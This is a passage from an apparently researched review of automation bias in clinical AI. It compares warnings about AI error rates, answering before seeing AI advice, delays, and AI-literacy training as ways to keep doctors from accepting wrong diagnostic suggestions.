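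It is also uncertain whether forcing works on clinical decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about defending people against manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment on psychiatric judgements of patients' risk of violence. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced among 373 participants, particularly those less inclined to effortful thinking. The sample was larger than in the experiment on judging meals, and the task was much closer to medicine.

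The same paper describes an attempt to make people do part of the reasoning themselves by showing them only part of the AI's solution. These people relied less on the AI's wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but people who saw the complete solution relied on them even less. This fits the theory that explanations help when they make answers easier to check. Withholding steps to provoke thought may remove what readers need to find the error.

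A general prompt to think also doesn't tell the doctor what to think about. If a rationale omits the woman's swollen calf, a more specific question would be more useful than a delay, such as which of her findings a panic attack would not explain. Zewe describes a related proposal, in which clinicians first give a hypothesis and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. The doctor who entered "panic attack" would see a clot in the lung as an alternative, with no argument for panic attack.

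This design is attractive because the AI would challenge the doctor's answer instead of replacing it. But Kostopoulou and colleagues gave GPs very similar late support, and accuracy was only two points higher than with no support. A language model could do better by explaining which findings point to the alternative. That explanation could also persuade a doctor to abandon a right answer, so a trial would have to include cases where the doctor's first diagnosis was correct.

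### Telling people how often the AI is wrong

A warning is much easier to introduce than a new workflow. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings using the invented Lyndsay syndrome, which Matute's team also used in its experiments with physicians. Participants classified pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased by whether they showed more dark or light cells. They judged 60 pictures with suggestions from a simulated AI that made a systematic error, then 25 more without the AI.

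The second part of the task measured whether people had picked up the AI's bias. In earlier research by the same team, people kept making a biased AI's mistakes after they stopped using it. If this happens to doctors, they would still make a faulty system's errors at first after the hospital replaced it.

In the first experiment, some of the 175 university students were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest nothing about its accuracy. Although the two figures are equivalent, students told the error rate followed fewer wrong suggestions and showed less bias later than those told the accuracy rate. In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning about possible errors and biases also reduced the later bias. In the third, with 243 people, those who used the AI made more errors than a group that never had it, even though the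 warning gave some protection.

The type of error the AI tended to make, missing disease or finding it where there was none, made no significant difference in either of the last two experiments. In a hospital, those two errors have very different consequences, so doctors might respond to them differently.

The results are encouraging because the experiments measured people's behavior rather than their stated trust in the AI. But the task was easy enough for participants to do well without help, so they could reject the AI's suggestions and lose almost nothing. That is seldom true of a doctor with a difficult case. The experiments therefore can't show whether a warning would make doctors reject good advice.

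Telling clinicians how well an AI performs may reduce their reliance on it. Vicente and Matute cite research by Kim and Song, who found that people told about an AI's performance were less likely to accept its recommendations than people told nothing. Whether the information emphasised errors or accuracy made no difference in that research, so the advantage of "20% wrong" over "80% right" may depend on the task.

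Warnings have done less when mistakes were harder to see. The students in Skitka's flight simulator study knew that their aid was fallible and still obeyed many of its wrong instructions. In the melanoma study by Ventura and colleagues, a demonstration of the AI's weaknesses did not lower people's trust in its predictions. A warning can persuade someone to look again, but that helps only if they then find the error. Recounting coloured cells will reveal a wrong count, but a doctor who rereads a plausible case for a panic attack may not find the error without going back to the notes.

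### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Training could teach doctors where to look, but *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* shows how much they can still defer to AI afterward. The trial's 44 physicians, from several institutions in Pakistan, had spent 20 hours learning what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

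The physicians had 75 minutes for the six cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

According to the registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), physicians earned points on the main score for naming plausible diagnoses, giving the evidence for and against each, choosing the best one and proposing next steps.

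| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The second row contains the figures of 76% and 90% that Ashoo's commentary presents as reasoning scores.

These averages probably understate the harm each error did. Half of the cases in the second group had sound advice. If physicians in that group did as well on those cases as the other group did, their reasoning scores on the flawed cases would be about 28 points lower than the other group's. Some physicians also never looked at the advice, so the loss among those who did may have been larger.

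The trial shows that trained physicians can be badly misled, even when they are free to ignore the AI. It doesn't show how well the training worked, because every participant had received it, leaving no untrained group for comparison. No group saw the wrong diagnoses without the surrounding text, so the trial also can't separate the effect of a wrong answer from that of its rationale.

To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to randomly assign physicians to training or no training, give half of each group flawed advice, and compare how much that advice lowered scores in the two groups. This trial would have to be much larger than the one in Pakistan. If trained physicians lost 14 points and untrained physicians lost 21, researchers would need about 240 physicians to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, judging by the precision of the Pakistan trial.

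The content of the course could matter as much as its length. Being told that language models make mistakes is different from being misled by one into a wrong diagnosis and finding out why. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in the treatment of severe infection, recommends simulations in which the AI's advice is deliberately wrong. It also recommends teaching clinicians to assess the patient independently first, to look for contradictions, and to pause when the AI disagrees with what they see at the bedside. The proposals are sensible, but the review does not test them.

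Practice on AI mistakes could also make doctors distrust AI too much. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early on followed its advice less afterwards, and they warn that a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to use it. If half the advice in a course is wrong, doctors might form a poor opinion of a system that is right nine times out of ten. Trainers could reduce this risk by including many cases where the AI is right and the doctor is likely to be wrong, and by telling doctors after each case whether they should have switched to the AI's answer. Measuring RAIR and RSR before and after the course would show whether doctors had become better at telling right advice from wrong or only more suspicious.

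A course alone may not be enough. Buçinca and colleagues cite older clinical research in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases in advance. That research concerned doctors' own reasoning, but a tired doctor may forget a lesson about AI as easily as one about bias.

### Ranking the measures

The table ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence that they reduce acceptance of wrong advice. Early lists come last because every list shown in the trial included the right diagnosis, although there is good evidence that they improve diagnosis overall.

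| Measure | Evidence on wrong advice | Risk of rejecting good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer before seeing the AI | Several experiments found less overreliance or anchoring; the effect among physicians in Xu and colleagues' study was inconclusive | High, especially among experts using a more accurate AI |
| State the risk of error | Three consistent experiments by one team, on an easy task with an invented disease | Likely, but these experiments could not measure it |
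| Wait, or click to see the advice | Helped in the meal experiment; forcing failed in psychiatric decisions | High for a button that doctors seldom press; probably lower for a wait |
| AI-literacy training | Trained physicians still lost 14 points; no untrained group for comparison | Unknown, and plausible if practice overstates the error rate |
| Broad list at the start | Not tested with the right diagnosis missing | Low, because the list recommends no single answer |

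The two top-ranked approaches, warnings and having clinicians answer before seeing the AI's answer, are close. Warnings have more consistent results, but researchers have tested answering first in more settings, including medical imaging. Only the experiment by Xu and colleagues varied both the order and the presence of a written rationale, and it had too few physicians to show whether answering first gives extra protection against a persuasive rationale.

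A hospital can vary when it shows the AI's advice. For sudden breathlessness, where a missed clot can kill, it could ask for the doctor's diagnosis before revealing the AI's. For a rash that the AI identifies much better than a family doctor does, it could show the advice at once. Doctors would then spend the extra minute, and risk sticking too firmly to their first diagnosis, only in cases where an independent judgement matters most. The hospital would have to sort patients by symptoms, because the diagnosis isn't known yet.
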